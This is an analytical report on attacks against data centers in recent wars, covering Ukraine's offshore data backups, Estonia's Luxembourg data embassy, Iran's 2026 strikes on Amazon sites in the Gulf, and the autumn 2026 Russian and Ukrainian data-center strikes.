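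Near the front, the connection is often through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. CSIS credits it with easing Delta's problems in places with poor internet. It also makes access depend on another company. NATO CCDCOE notes that SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, declined to activate coverage for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's Black Sea fleet. In such a case, forces may be unable to reach the data they need for an operation even though it is safe.

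Ukraine borders four NATO members by land, so fiber cables can run west without crossing a sea or hostile territory. Jarnecki regards connectivity as mainly a technical problem for countries that border partners, and as a larger risk for those that rely on subsea cables. An island state that copied Ukraine's plan could lose access to its government's records after a few cable cuts. Maxwell said that interest in foreign backups was especially strong in East Asia, where several governments face that risk.

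### Depending on companies

The companies' help was fast and mostly free at first. By December 2022, Amazon's work had cost about $75 million. But the arrangements made in the emergency are hard to undo. NATO CCDCOE surveyed 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organizations in 2025 and found that over 85 percent of the organizations relied heavily on American technology providers. Technical experts told the researchers that changing providers would mean rebuilding whole systems, and several organizations worried about how they would pay once the subsidies end. The sample is small, but it includes military and government bodies.

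Ukraine tried to limit the problem in 2024 with rules against dependence on a single supplier, but it has not tried to bring the data home, and in February 2025 the government decided that registers could stay abroad after the war. A co-founder of the Ukrainian provider Gigacloud has objected to state data coming under foreign jurisdiction (dev.ua's *Ukrainian databases, including state confidential information, will go beyond the territory*). He would gain business if the data stayed in Ukraine, though the loss of control he describes is real. Most people in the survey accepted that loss because they thought Russian attacks endangered the data more than foreign courts did.

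### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia had dealt with the question of foreign courts years earlier. According to Euronews (2019), it suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 made its officials think harder about invasion. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential government data in a server room there, which both countries call a data embassy.

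Under the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2017), the room holding Estonia's data is inviolable, so Luxembourg's police, courts and soldiers may not enter without Estonia's approval. That approval is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. Nobody may search or seize the data, and the equipment is immune from legal process. Luxembourg must protect the room to the same standard as its own facilities. Either side may end the agreement with 24 months' notice.

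One clause in Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg provides for a possible occupation of Estonia. If the agreement ends and Luxembourg can't identify Estonia's authorized representative, it must guard the data as it would its own archives and hand it only to a legal representative of Estonia, so a puppet government in Tallinn could not get the data simply by asking for it.

Estonia wanted a treaty because the Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, might not cover a server room. Laura Kask, who spoke for the Estonian side in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, said her country did not want to be the first to test the point in court. Luxembourg's parliamentary file on the agreement, *Projet de loi 7185* (2017), states that the treaty applies the convention's protections to the site without making it an embassy or giving any person immunity.

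Estonia's data embassy is less capable than its reputation suggests. Jarnecki found in 2025 that it ran no live services and would not take over automatically if the data centers in Estonia failed. On the government's promotional site e-Estonia, *Data Embassy* describes it as able to run the most critical services as well as store backups. Both accounts can be true, since the equipment may be able to run services that nobody has set up on it. One of Jarnecki's interviewees thought a government in exile could function for about five years with the stored data, digital identity cards and online voting.

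Ukraine does not appear to have obtained similar immunity. Data Center Dynamics reported that in 2022 it was negotiating with Estonia, France and others over technical matters, personal data and whether the host would help to fight off a cyberattack. Accounts of its storage in Poland and with the American companies mention contracts and laws but no inviolable premises. If a local court ordered a search in an ordinary commercial cloud region, Ukraine would have to rely on encryption, its contract and the host's goodwill. The lack of immunity matters little while the hosts support Ukraine, but it could matter a great deal after a change of government in Poland or the United States.

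### Attacking data in a NATO state

Legal immunity restrains the host but doesn't protect Ukraine's data from a Russian attack. That protection comes from the host's borders and allies. To destroy a Ukrainian register in a Polish data center, Russia would have to learn which building held it, get a missile past air defenses and then do the same for any copy in another country. Destroying even one copy this way would be an armed attack on a NATO member and would risk war with the alliance's three nuclear powers. Article 5 of the NATO treaty commits every member to assist, though each decides what action is necessary.

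Russia's conduct online in the first months partly fits this reasoning. Microsoft detected Russian attempts to break into 128 organizations in 42 countries outside Ukraine, with Poland among the main targets, but described them as spying. It also judged that Russia had carefully confined its destructive malware to networks inside Ukraine. But at least one attack, on the American company Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network on the day of the invasion, also knocked out modems in other European countries. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for it. Fear of NATO may not be the only reason for whatever restraint Russia showed. In 2017 the Russian program NotPetya had spread from Ukraine around the world, and Russia may simply have wanted to avoid another such accident.

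Russia would gain more from striking Delta, which helps Ukrainian drones find Russian troops, than from striking the land register, and Jarnecki considers it unsettled whether hosting Delta could make a data center abroad a lawful target. The protection of being abroad also depends on how the attacker expects the host country and its allies to respond. Iran struck data centers in Gulf states that host American forces but have no treaty like NATO's.

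Data centers that remain in Ukraine lack even that protection, and Russia struck some of them in autumn 2026. For the systems that have moved abroad, Russia has less risky options than bombing Poland. Its saboteurs can cut cables and its hackers can steal an administrator's password, and the government can deny involvement. Inside Ukraine, Russian forces can jam satellite terminals or bomb power stations. A drone crew that loses its connection this way gets no new reports from Delta, even if the servers are safe.

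## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf, 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* described this as probably the first publicly confirmed case of combat damage to a hyperscale data center run by an American company. Some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf had no copies of their data abroad, whereas Ukrainian officials had made such copies before a Russian missile hit a government data center in 2022. Amazon posted frequent notices about the outage, so there is good evidence about the technical damage, but much less about whether any military work ran in the buildings.

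### Dating the attacks

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that weekend. *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, from The Record, reports that Iran fired back at neighboring countries, hitting airports, hotels and energy sites as well as American bases. The outage tracker IsDown kept a timed copy of Amazon's notices from the UAE in *Increased Error Rates* (2026). The first Emirati data center caught fire at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, after "objects" struck it. The second began to fail more than 17 hours later, just before 10 a.m. on March 2. IsDown also recorded Amazon's first notice about Bahrain, posted three minutes before the second Emirati failure began. Amazon blamed "localized" power trouble for a day and a half before it acknowledged the drone strikes.

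RUSI's commentary puts the first strikes before sunrise on March 1. This may be a time-zone error, because Amazon's notices use Pacific time, and 4:30 a.m. in Seattle is 4:30 p.m. in Dubai. The time difference may also explain why some accounts date all three hits to March 1, since it was still that evening in Seattle when the second Emirati site and the Bahraini one failed.

CNN's overview, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026), dates the first attack on the Bahraini site to April 30, but Amazon had reported the first damage in Bahrain eight weeks earlier. April 30 is the date of a notice on Amazon's dashboard, which was still the latest one when Iran attacked again in July (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026).

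| Date in 2026 | Place | Event | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1 | UAE | Drone damages one Amazon zone | Amazon |
| March 2 | UAE | Drone damages a second Amazon zone | Amazon |
| March 2 | Bahrain | Nearby drone strike damages one Amazon zone | Amazon |
| March 11 | Tehran | Missile destroys a Bank Sepah data center | Press reports |
| By March 24 | Bahrain | Drone activity disrupts the region again | Press reports, Amazon |
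| April 1 | Bahrain | Strike starts a fire at an Amazon facility | Bahrain's interior ministry |
| April 2 | Dubai | Iran claims a hit on an Oracle data center | Iran only; Dubai denies it |
| April 4 | Dubai | Debris falls on Oracle's office building | Dubai's media office |
| July 18 and 21 | Askar, Bahrain | Iran hits a site with Amazon equipment | Conflict monitor, satellite images |
| July 24 | Zallaq, Bahrain | Iran hits a second site | Conflict monitor, satellite images |

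Amazon did not list the late March disruption as a new event on its dashboard (w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, 2026), but it said in a separate statement that the conflict had disrupted its Bahrain region. It declined to comment on the April 1 strike (Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*), but Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that its crews had fought a fire at the facility (News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*, 2026).

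The evidence for a strike on Oracle is much weaker than the evidence for Amazon. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs Iran's missile force, said on April 2 that it had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai as well as Amazon in Bahrain (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026)). Dubai called the Oracle report false, according to Khaleej Times' *'Fake news'* (2026). The next day, the emirate's media office said that debris from an intercepted projectile had fallen on the front of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district, and injured nobody (Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026)). Officials have therefore confirmed minor damage to an office but have not confirmed any damage to an Oracle data center.

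By July the June 17 ceasefire had collapsed, and Iran attacked Bahrain again. The IRGC said on July 21 that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there with cruise missiles. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded two strikes on the site in Askar and one on a site in Zallaq, according to ICT Business. Satellite images confirmed damage in both towns but did not show how severe it was (Drecksler (2026), in *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*).

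CNN counts at least five data centers attacked by Iran and the United States. Phoenix TV's summary of the CNN report includes the Tehran bank in that number. Two sites in the UAE, two in Bahrain and the bank add up to five. Drecksler counts four, which matches Amazon's sites alone.

### How the loss of two zones defeated the design

The UAE region's three availability zones could have absorbed the loss of two only if each was at most one third full, because the remaining zone would have had to take on the work of all three. Amazon has not published how busy the region was. If each zone was 60 percent full, losing one would have put the other two at 90 percent, and losing a second would have left the last with 180 percent of the work it could handle.

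The loss of the first zone went roughly as the engineers had planned. Amazon said that customers who ran their applications across several zones were not affected. Within hours, though, it warned of longer waits for new servers, because displaced customers were all requesting them in the two remaining zones. Some customers also couldn't move their network addresses from failed servers to working ones, a problem Amazon fixed about four hours before the second zone failed.

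After that, nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region. Servers already running in the third zone should have kept running, but customers who had planned to start replacements after a failure could not do so. A customer who had followed Amazon's standard advice, and spread nine servers evenly across the three zones for work that needed six, was left with three.

Whether stored data survives also depends on how many zones are lost. A storage service can split a file into redundant pieces across N zones so that the pieces in any m of them are enough to rebuild it. The file then survives the loss of N − m zones and takes up N/m times its original size. If any two of three zones are enough, the file survives one loss and takes up 1.5 times the space. A full copy in every zone would survive two losses but take up three times the space. Amazon designed S3, its main storage service,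 to withstand the loss of one zone. S3 kept working normally after the first hit, but customers saw high failure rates after the second. By March 3, engineers had changed the software so that customers could save new files and read them back, but full access to older files still depended on repairing the damaged buildings.

The strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services, including the web console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems. Many customers therefore lost these tools while Amazon was telling them to move their systems elsewhere. Amazon partly restored the console within about 16 hours.

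According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, losing several zones at once breaks standard recovery plans. A company that used neighboring Bahrain as its backup for the UAE would have found both regions damaged on the same morning. On March 2, Amazon advised Emirati customers to move, "ideally" to Europe.

At the first site, the fire department shut off both the main power and the backup generators while it fought the fire. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some buildings.

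### Recovery and permanent loss

Amazon's recovery forecasts got steadily worse. On March 1 it expected to restore power within hours, but on March 2 it said this would take at least a day. By April 30 it expected the work to take several months and had suspended relevant billing in both regions. On September 15 it gave up on recovering some of the data, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

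In the UAE, customers permanently lost whatever they kept only in the first zone that Iran hit. Amazon is still working on the other two zones, one of which it had described as operating normally in March. In Bahrain, customers permanently lost everything they held only in that region. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a copy of the dashboard, reproduces Amazon's explanation that the damage spanned several zones and "exceeded" what its services could withstand. Bahrain, like the UAE, has three zones, according to AWS's *Now Open*. One failed in March and a second in April, which made the whole region unavailable.

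Customers in Bahrain had some time to move their data. The database company MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases on Amazon's servers, kept a dated log (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). On March 2 it told customers with copies in other regions to expect little or no effect, and most of its Bahraini service was probably still usable. By March 26 customers could no longer change their Bahraini databases, and by April 1 the databases had stopped working and nobody could move them or restore them from backups held there. That left between three and four weeks to copy the data elsewhere, which Amazon says most customers did. They could do so because the attacks on Bahrain came weeks apart and the network links out of the country kept working. They would have had no such warning if every zone had been hit on one night.

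Moving services between zones in Bahrain was harder than the plans assumed, even though only one zone was damaged. The software company Kong tried to move its service to other Bahraini zones on March 2, but critical Amazon services were not responding (Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026)). The same day, it set up a read-only substitute that let customers connect and download their settings but not change them.

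In an internal memo seen by Kantrowitz (2026), Amazon also told staff to deprioritize both regions and not to expect normal redundancy while it freed as much capacity as it could for customers. There is no public evidence that the company had to choose between military customers and others.

The July missiles had no visible effect on service, because the Bahrain region had been down since April. BTW Media found no new impact on Amazon's status page, and Tom's Hardware noted that Amazon had already moved its customers elsewhere. The missiles may have destroyed equipment that Amazon hoped to repair, but Amazon's September statement does not separate the damage by date.

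### Who used the buildings?

Iran has given several reasons for attacking the data centers. According to RUSI, the IRGC told state media in March that it wanted to find out the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. It described the July 21 strike as retaliation for American attacks on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, and said separately that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Iranian statements that week also called the Bahraini site a key point for exchanging military information, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

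The IRGC has publicly justified its targeting largely by citing the companies' general activities. When it threatened 18 American firms on March 31, it pointed to their defense contracts and data processing, according to EnterpriseAM's *Dubai property market keeps its head above water in 1Q*. Amazon holds large American military contracts and hosts the targeting system Maven. But those contracts do not show that any military program ran in Bahrain, and the Iranian statements quoted in the press do not identify one.

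DefenseScoop asked Amazon whether the three sites held American government or military workloads, and a spokesperson referred the reporter to the public dashboard without answering. The Pentagon did not immediately respond. Amazon's failure to answer is weak evidence either way, because cloud companies rarely discuss where a customer's work runs, especially during a war.

Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor who runs the company Zephr.xyz, told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps classified and sensitive government operations, including work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, in the United States. He does not speak for Amazon, but his account is consistent with the Pentagon's rule on where cloud data may be stored, which allows exceptions.

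Gorman added that the sites could have held data from contractors or data that forces do not use in operations. The Pentagon might not know which of its suppliers in the region depended on Amazon.

Amazon and Google also have long-term contracts with the Israeli military, according to RUSI. Amazon has run a cloud region in Israel since 2023, which would be a more likely location for Israeli military work than Bahrain or the UAE. There is no public evidence that Israel used the Gulf sites.

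The Bahraini and Emirati governments both used Amazon's data centers. Amazon publicity reviewed by DefenseScoop suggests that Bahrain has moved around 85 percent of its government data to Amazon's Bahrain region since 2019. The Emirati sites served government, financial and logistics customers. Neither government has said which services it lost, or whether its armed forces had data or systems in the buildings.

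Iran's claim is least convincing for July. Amazon's Bahrain region had by then been unavailable for more than three months, so it could not have been running ordinary cloud work for American intelligence. The Askar building is part of a larger group of facilities run by Batelco, Bahrain's main telecom operator, and might have held other customers' equipment. Iran would need evidence of such equipment to support its claim.

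### Effect on American operations

There is no published measurement of any effect on American forces. The pace of the bombing offers a rough check. Taking as round numbers the totals for the first 24 hours, the first 96 hours (Stanley's figure for targets hit with Maven's help) and the first 38 days,

days 2 to 4: (2,000 − 1,000) / 3 ≈ 333 targets a day

days 5 to 38: (13,000 − 2,000) / 34 ≈ 324 targets a day.

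Iran hit the Amazon sites on the second and third days of the campaign. The average hardly changed afterward, so the loss of the three sites did not cripple American targeting, as one would expect if Maven's main copies are in the United States. The totals are too coarse to show a disruption of a day or two, and they don't measure effects on repairs, supplies or contractors' paperwork. A proper test would compare how many aircraft were ready to fly and how late deliveries ran before and after March 1.

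On July 24, the day of the Zallaq strike, Iran said it had also sent drones against American forces in Bahrain, targeting fuel tanks, warehouses and barracks at Isa Air Base (L'Orient Today's *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait* (2026)). Such damage would affect air operations more directly than losing a commercial cloud region.

### Why Iran attacked data centers

Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI think Iran very probably meant to hit the Emirati sites, since its drones could reliably strike targets that large. Iran's intention in the first Bahrain strike is less clear because the drone landed near the site, and NDTV also treats it as uncertain. Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest three motives for the attacks, and Iran may have had all three.

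One possible motive for the strikes is economic pressure. The Gulf states have spent heavily to attract technology companies, and drone strikes damage their reputation as a safe place to invest. American technology companies also support the US stock market, so attacking them gives Iran a way to put pressure on Washington. Every drone that defenders shoot down also uses up an interceptor. Iran's later threats are consistent with this motive. In November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, warned that if the United States attacked again, Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by hitting data centers in the region (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

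The costs so far have been uneven. Insurers have raised prices, and some no longer want to cover data centers in the Gulf, Goldman reports. The strikes have barely affected Amazon as a whole. Its cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after the worst of the damage, and the company still planned to spend $220 billion that year, mostly on new infrastructure, according to Haranas. The Gulf states have more to lose because their plans depend on these sites. They have pledged over $2 trillion in AI-related investment with the United States, on condition that they drop equivalent Chinese technology.

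The second explanation is that Iran struck the data centers because of their military use, or to find out whether they had any. If Iran destroyed a building and then saw American or Israeli operations falter, it would have discovered a dependence that no public document revealed. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew beforehand whether either country had military workloads there, so it could not have counted on such a result. This is also a crude way to gather intelligence, because software can move to another region before the attacker notices anything, and a force that carries on as usual may have had either no work in the building or a good backup.

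Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts more weight on the military connection. It argues that Washington first made investment in these data centers a test of loyalty and then also gave them a military use. The terms of the Gulf investment deals fit the first claim, but the claim of military use needs evidence of American military work at particular Gulf sites, and no such evidence is public for the buildings Iran hit.

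The third explanation is that the strikes were meant to cause disruption. In March they interrupted banking, payments and business software across the region, affecting people far from any military base. Gorman also sees the drones as more of a political and economic tool than a tactical one.

All three motives were plausible in March, but two were much less so by July, when the Bahrain region had no working public services left to disrupt and little for Iran to discover. The attack could still raise the cost of rebuilding and strike an American company in return for an attack on Iranian infrastructure, and the IRGC presented it as retaliation. Raising costs and retaliating therefore explain the whole series of strikes better than any plan to weaken American forces, though some Iranian commanders may have believed their own claims about intelligence support.

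Iran's published target lists show the same mixture. The news agency Tasnim published a list on March 11 that included offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in the Gulf and Israel, and it wrote of a widening "infrastructure warfare" (Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*). CNN's count of 29 targets presumably refers to this list. The March 31 list named 18 companies, including Apple, Meta and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so the two numbers do not conflict. An attacker interested only in military computing would have little reason to list sales offices or a bank.

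### The strike on Bank Sepah

Tasnim published its list within hours of an attack on an Iranian data center. In that attack, early on March 11, a missile destroyed a Tehran building belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) called the building the bank's digital security center. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called it a branch full of employees and promised revenge. Iranian media reported deaths but gave no number. Goldman attributes the attack to the United States. Other accounts name the United States and Israel together, and NDTV writes only that one of them apparently fired the missile.

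Bank Sepah pays most of the salaries of Iran's armed forces, including the IRGC. The Jerusalem Post reported that the strike hit while the bank was processing military pay and would probably stop those payments for a time. The timing and the choice of bank suggest that the attackers wanted to interrupt the payroll. Geopolitical Monitor describes the strike as part of a longer American and Israeli campaign of sanctions and cyberattacks on Iran's banks, meant to weaken the government's ability to hold out. Both motives are outside interpretations, and neither publication quotes an American or Israeli official explaining the choice of target.

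The military connection is much clearer here than at the Amazon sites, although the building belonged to a state bank and was not part of a commercial cloud. The strike's effect is harder to establish. Online banking was down afterward, though card services still worked, but an apparent cyberattack had already disrupted Bank Sepah and another state bank, Bank Melli, the day before the strike. No reliable public figure exists for how many soldiers went unpaid or for how long, and the Jerusalem Post expected the bank to look for other ways to pay them.

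Months of late pay could damage morale and recruitment, but late pay did not stop Iran from retaliating in the short term. Iran struck Amazon in Bahrain again three weeks after losing the building, and it was still firing cruise missiles in July.

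## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centers, autumn 2026

In September 2026 Russia began a series of drone strikes on data centers and internet providers in Kyiv. Ukraine replied in October with strikes on sites belonging to Yandex, the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the social network VKontakte. Both armies were in daily combat, so a serious loss of military computing would probably have had visible effects within days.

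### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

The earliest named target was De Novo, a data center in Kyiv. Russia attacked it overnight into September 18, according to *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sputnik quoted a military expert, Yan Gagin, who expected the attack to significantly affect the processing of intelligence data, but he spoke within hours of the attack, before anyone could have measured an effect.

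Heavier strikes followed on three consecutive days. On September 23, drones damaged data centers that held equipment of two internet providers, Utels and Pautina. Ukraine's digital ministry counted about 100,000 households with internet problems in and around Kyiv. That is about one household in twenty, assuming 2.5 people per household and the prewar population of roughly 4.7 million in the city and its region. A strike on a facility where internet companies exchange traffic cut off customers of a third provider, Crazy Network, as far away as the Khmelnytskyi region, well to the west.

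Recovery times varied a lot. Utels restored service to most of its customers within about two hours, but Pautina temporarily lost nearly half its network, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*.

Overnight into September 24, Russia damaged the hosting company CityHost's equipment and destroyed a data center used by another host, MiroHost. On September 25 it hit Datagroup and Cosmonova, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) dates the Cosmonova strike to September 26 and reports that the company had to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. Cosmonova said its customers' data survived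 in backups at distant sites. Both companies had reason to reassure their customers, but those customers could easily have disproved a false claim that services were still running.

On September 27 Russia's defense ministry announced strikes on data centers of Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, a large mobile operator. By October 8 the Russian strikes had damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, counted at least six damaged data centers in late September. Both counts can be correct because several companies often rent space in one building.

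### Did the strikes affect Ukraine's forces?

Russia's defense ministry said the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. It also said the strikes on Omega Telecom and Kyivstar had cut off internet services that soldiers used, forcing a "digital detox" on them, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). The ministry had an interest in making both claims, because they presented attacks on household internet providers as attacks on an army. The press accounts of its statements include no evidence such as captured documents or intercepted messages.

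Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads the Ukrainian parliament's subcommittee on cybersecurity and government communications, contradicted the ministry. According to NV, he said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks. Ukraine would have good reason to hide such damage from Russia, so his denial is not strong evidence either. NV published his denial on September 26, so it covers only the first strikes.

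Fedienko and the ministry could both be partly right. Soldiers use the ordinary internet to talk to their families, and reportedly for some tactical communications, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford. A strike on a commercial provider could therefore cut off some soldiers' phones and laptops while leaving the army's own networks intact.

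NetBlocks, a group that measures internet connectivity, provides the most independent evidence. It detected partial losses at four providers after the September 23 attack. That confirms the civilian outage, but measurements of public networks can't show whether a closed military network failed. A better test would be to compare how many enemy positions Ukrainian troops reported each day on Delta, the army's shared battlefield map, before and after the strikes. Delta's main data is probably abroad, so the strikes in Kyiv are unlikely to have destroyed it, though they may have cut some users' connections to it.

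The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group often critical of Moscow, interpreted Russia's strikes as an economic campaign. Its September 25 assessment, as summarized by NV, argued that Russia's ground offensives of 2026 had failed and that the Kremlin was looking for other ways to win. Russia had already stepped up its attacks on ports, railways and logistics. This is an inference about motive, but the choice of targets supports it, since hitting a household internet provider would do little to stop intelligence work. The two explanations can overlap, though, because damage to railways and internet links can also hinder an army over several months.

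### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers

Ukraine hit three Yandex data centers in four days, then struck a Sberbank site and a data center serving VKontakte, Russia's counterpart to Facebook. Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine, along with maps, email, taxi and payment services, and rents cloud computing to more than 50,000 businesses. Most of the dates below come from *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

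| October 2026 | Place | Company | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire; whole site stopped |
| 9 | Kaluga region | Yandex | Several modules disabled |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Whole site stopped |
| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Site under construction; bank reported no disruption |
| 16 | Vladimir | Yandex | Second attack on the same site |
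| 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte | Company disclosed little |

It was unclear at first whether the strike at Sasovo was aimed at Yandex's data center or at an arms supplier. The data center occupies part of the former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that Britain sanctioned in 2024 for its links to the defense industry. That evening President Volodymyr Zelensky described the strike as a response to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers, and the next day's strike in Kaluga made it clear that Ukraine was targeting Russian data centers.

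The open-source investigators Dnipro Osint estimated that fire destroyed a third of the Sasovo data center (cited in Feoktistov, *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner*, 2026). Yandex had previously called the damaged data center in Kaluga its most powerful in Russia (The Insider, *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*, 2026). The company said it was very difficult to predict when the equipment would work again (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026).

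In a separate attack, Ukraine hit a Russian finance ministry data center that reportedly holds tax databases and other state registers (Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*). It is the clearest government target in the Ukrainian campaign, although tax records are civilian data.

### Why drills for losing one site were not enough

Yandex had practiced for an accident that disabled one of its data centers. ABC News and DIESL say it has six, while Antoniuk and KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story, say five. None of them lists the sites, so the difference may come from whether they count a new, small or rented one. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* describes four availability zones in Yandex's public cloud, but these needn't match its buildings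 one for one, and some buildings may serve only the company's own products.

The disagreement matters little for the drills, because a company with equal-sized sites that keeps only enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one will be far over capacity after losing three.

| Number of sites | Highest safe use, one lost | Highest safe use, three lost | Load on survivors if planned for one loss but three fail |
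| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 80% | 40% | 200% |
| 6 | 83% | 50% | 167% |

Yandex has not published how full its sites were, the sites differ in size, and Kaluga lost only part of its equipment, so the real overload was probably smaller than these figures. But to be ready to lose three sites, Yandex would have had to leave half or more of its equipment idle, and few companies would pay for that just to guard against accidents.

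A drill also assumes that the remaining sites stay safe. On October 8 Yandex moved workloads from Sasovo to other facilities and warned that customers might not be able to create new resources in its cloud. Disruptions spread to more Russian websites during the day, and Meduza suggests that moving the workloads may have caused some of them. Drones hit Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. Some of the displaced work may well have gone to one of those sites and then had to move again. New servers take far longer than a day or two to buy and install.

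Yandex also sent customers to its competitors, including Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud. A week later Ukraine struck the data center serving VKontakte, which has the same owner as VK Cloud. It is unclear whether any former Yandex customers had workloads running in that building.

Yandex stored each file that customers uploaded to its cloud storage in all four availability zones. Customers who rented virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware) had to arrange their own backups. On November 10 Yandex said it had restored access to about 97 percent of the affected customer data and that the other 3 percent was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Much of the lost data was presumably on virtual machines without backups.

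### What stopped working in Russia

NetBlocks measured Yandex's connectivity at about 70 percent of normal on October 8. More than 30 of the company's services were temporarily unavailable over the following days. Yandex Pay customers could not get into their accounts, and users also reported problems at T-Bank, the classified-ad site Avito and the Russian Railways website. Some arbitration courts, which hear commercial disputes in Russia, reportedly canceled or postponed sessions and lost access to databases. DIESL also lists glucose monitors and the St. Petersburg airport website as affected. Taxi and food delivery apps failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which were not parties to the war.

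Sberbank's first deputy chief executive said on October 14 that all the bank's systems were working normally after the strike on its Balakovo data center. The site was still being built (The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026)), so it had no services to interrupt. This is a simpler explanation than the one KSL reported from some Russian commentators, who took the statement as proof that Sberbank protects its data centers better than Yandex does. According to DIESL, damage at Yandex from the earlier attacks did affect Sberbank's AI assistant.

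Most services were running again by November 11. The newspaper Kommersant estimated that repairing the buildings and equipment would take about six months, and most experts in the Associated Press story expected it to take months or even years.

The Moscow Times reports that the struck facilities had held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. DIESL puts the national total at 4.2 gigawatts, much of it used for cryptocurrency mining. Eleven percent of that total would be about 460 megawatts, or three times the power supply approved for the first 100,000 GPUs at xAI's Colossus in Memphis. That much capacity seems implausible for these sites, so the 11 percent probably refers to a smaller total that excludes mining.

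### Damage to Russian AI computing

Ukraine hit the sites that housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers, which the company used to train neural networks. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. In June 2026, Chervonenkis ranked 101st, Galushkin 134th and Lyapunov 161st in the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Chervonenkis had ranked 19th in 2021, but sanctions made it hard to upgrade, and all three machines use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. They rank even lower among AI sites worldwide, because many companies never submit their largest clusters to the list.

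By mid-October neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether the drones damaged any supercomputer. If the fire at Sasovo reached the machines, Yandex lost chips it can't easily replace. Even if the fire didn't reach them, the machines may have stood idle without power or cooling. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, an activist group, told Reuters that Russian buyers have to import such chips through indirect routes and at high prices. He told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia far behind in AI.

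A rough calculation suggests a more limited setback. Sberbank estimates that it and Yandex trail the leading American and Chinese companies by up to nine months. If Yandex could train no models during six months of repairs while its rivals kept their pace, its gap would grow to about 15 months. The gap would grow less if the machines survived or Yandex rented others, and more if sanctions stopped it from replacing burned chips. Sberbank still has two working supercomputers, and the better one is in Moscow. The strike on Balakovo may instead have delayed a future machine that was due to start work in 2027 and that the state news agency RIA Novosti had described as Russia's biggest.

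The strikes also disrupted inference. Yandex's virtual assistant Alisa and several AI chatbots had lasting problems in October. Inference is easier to move to another site than training is.

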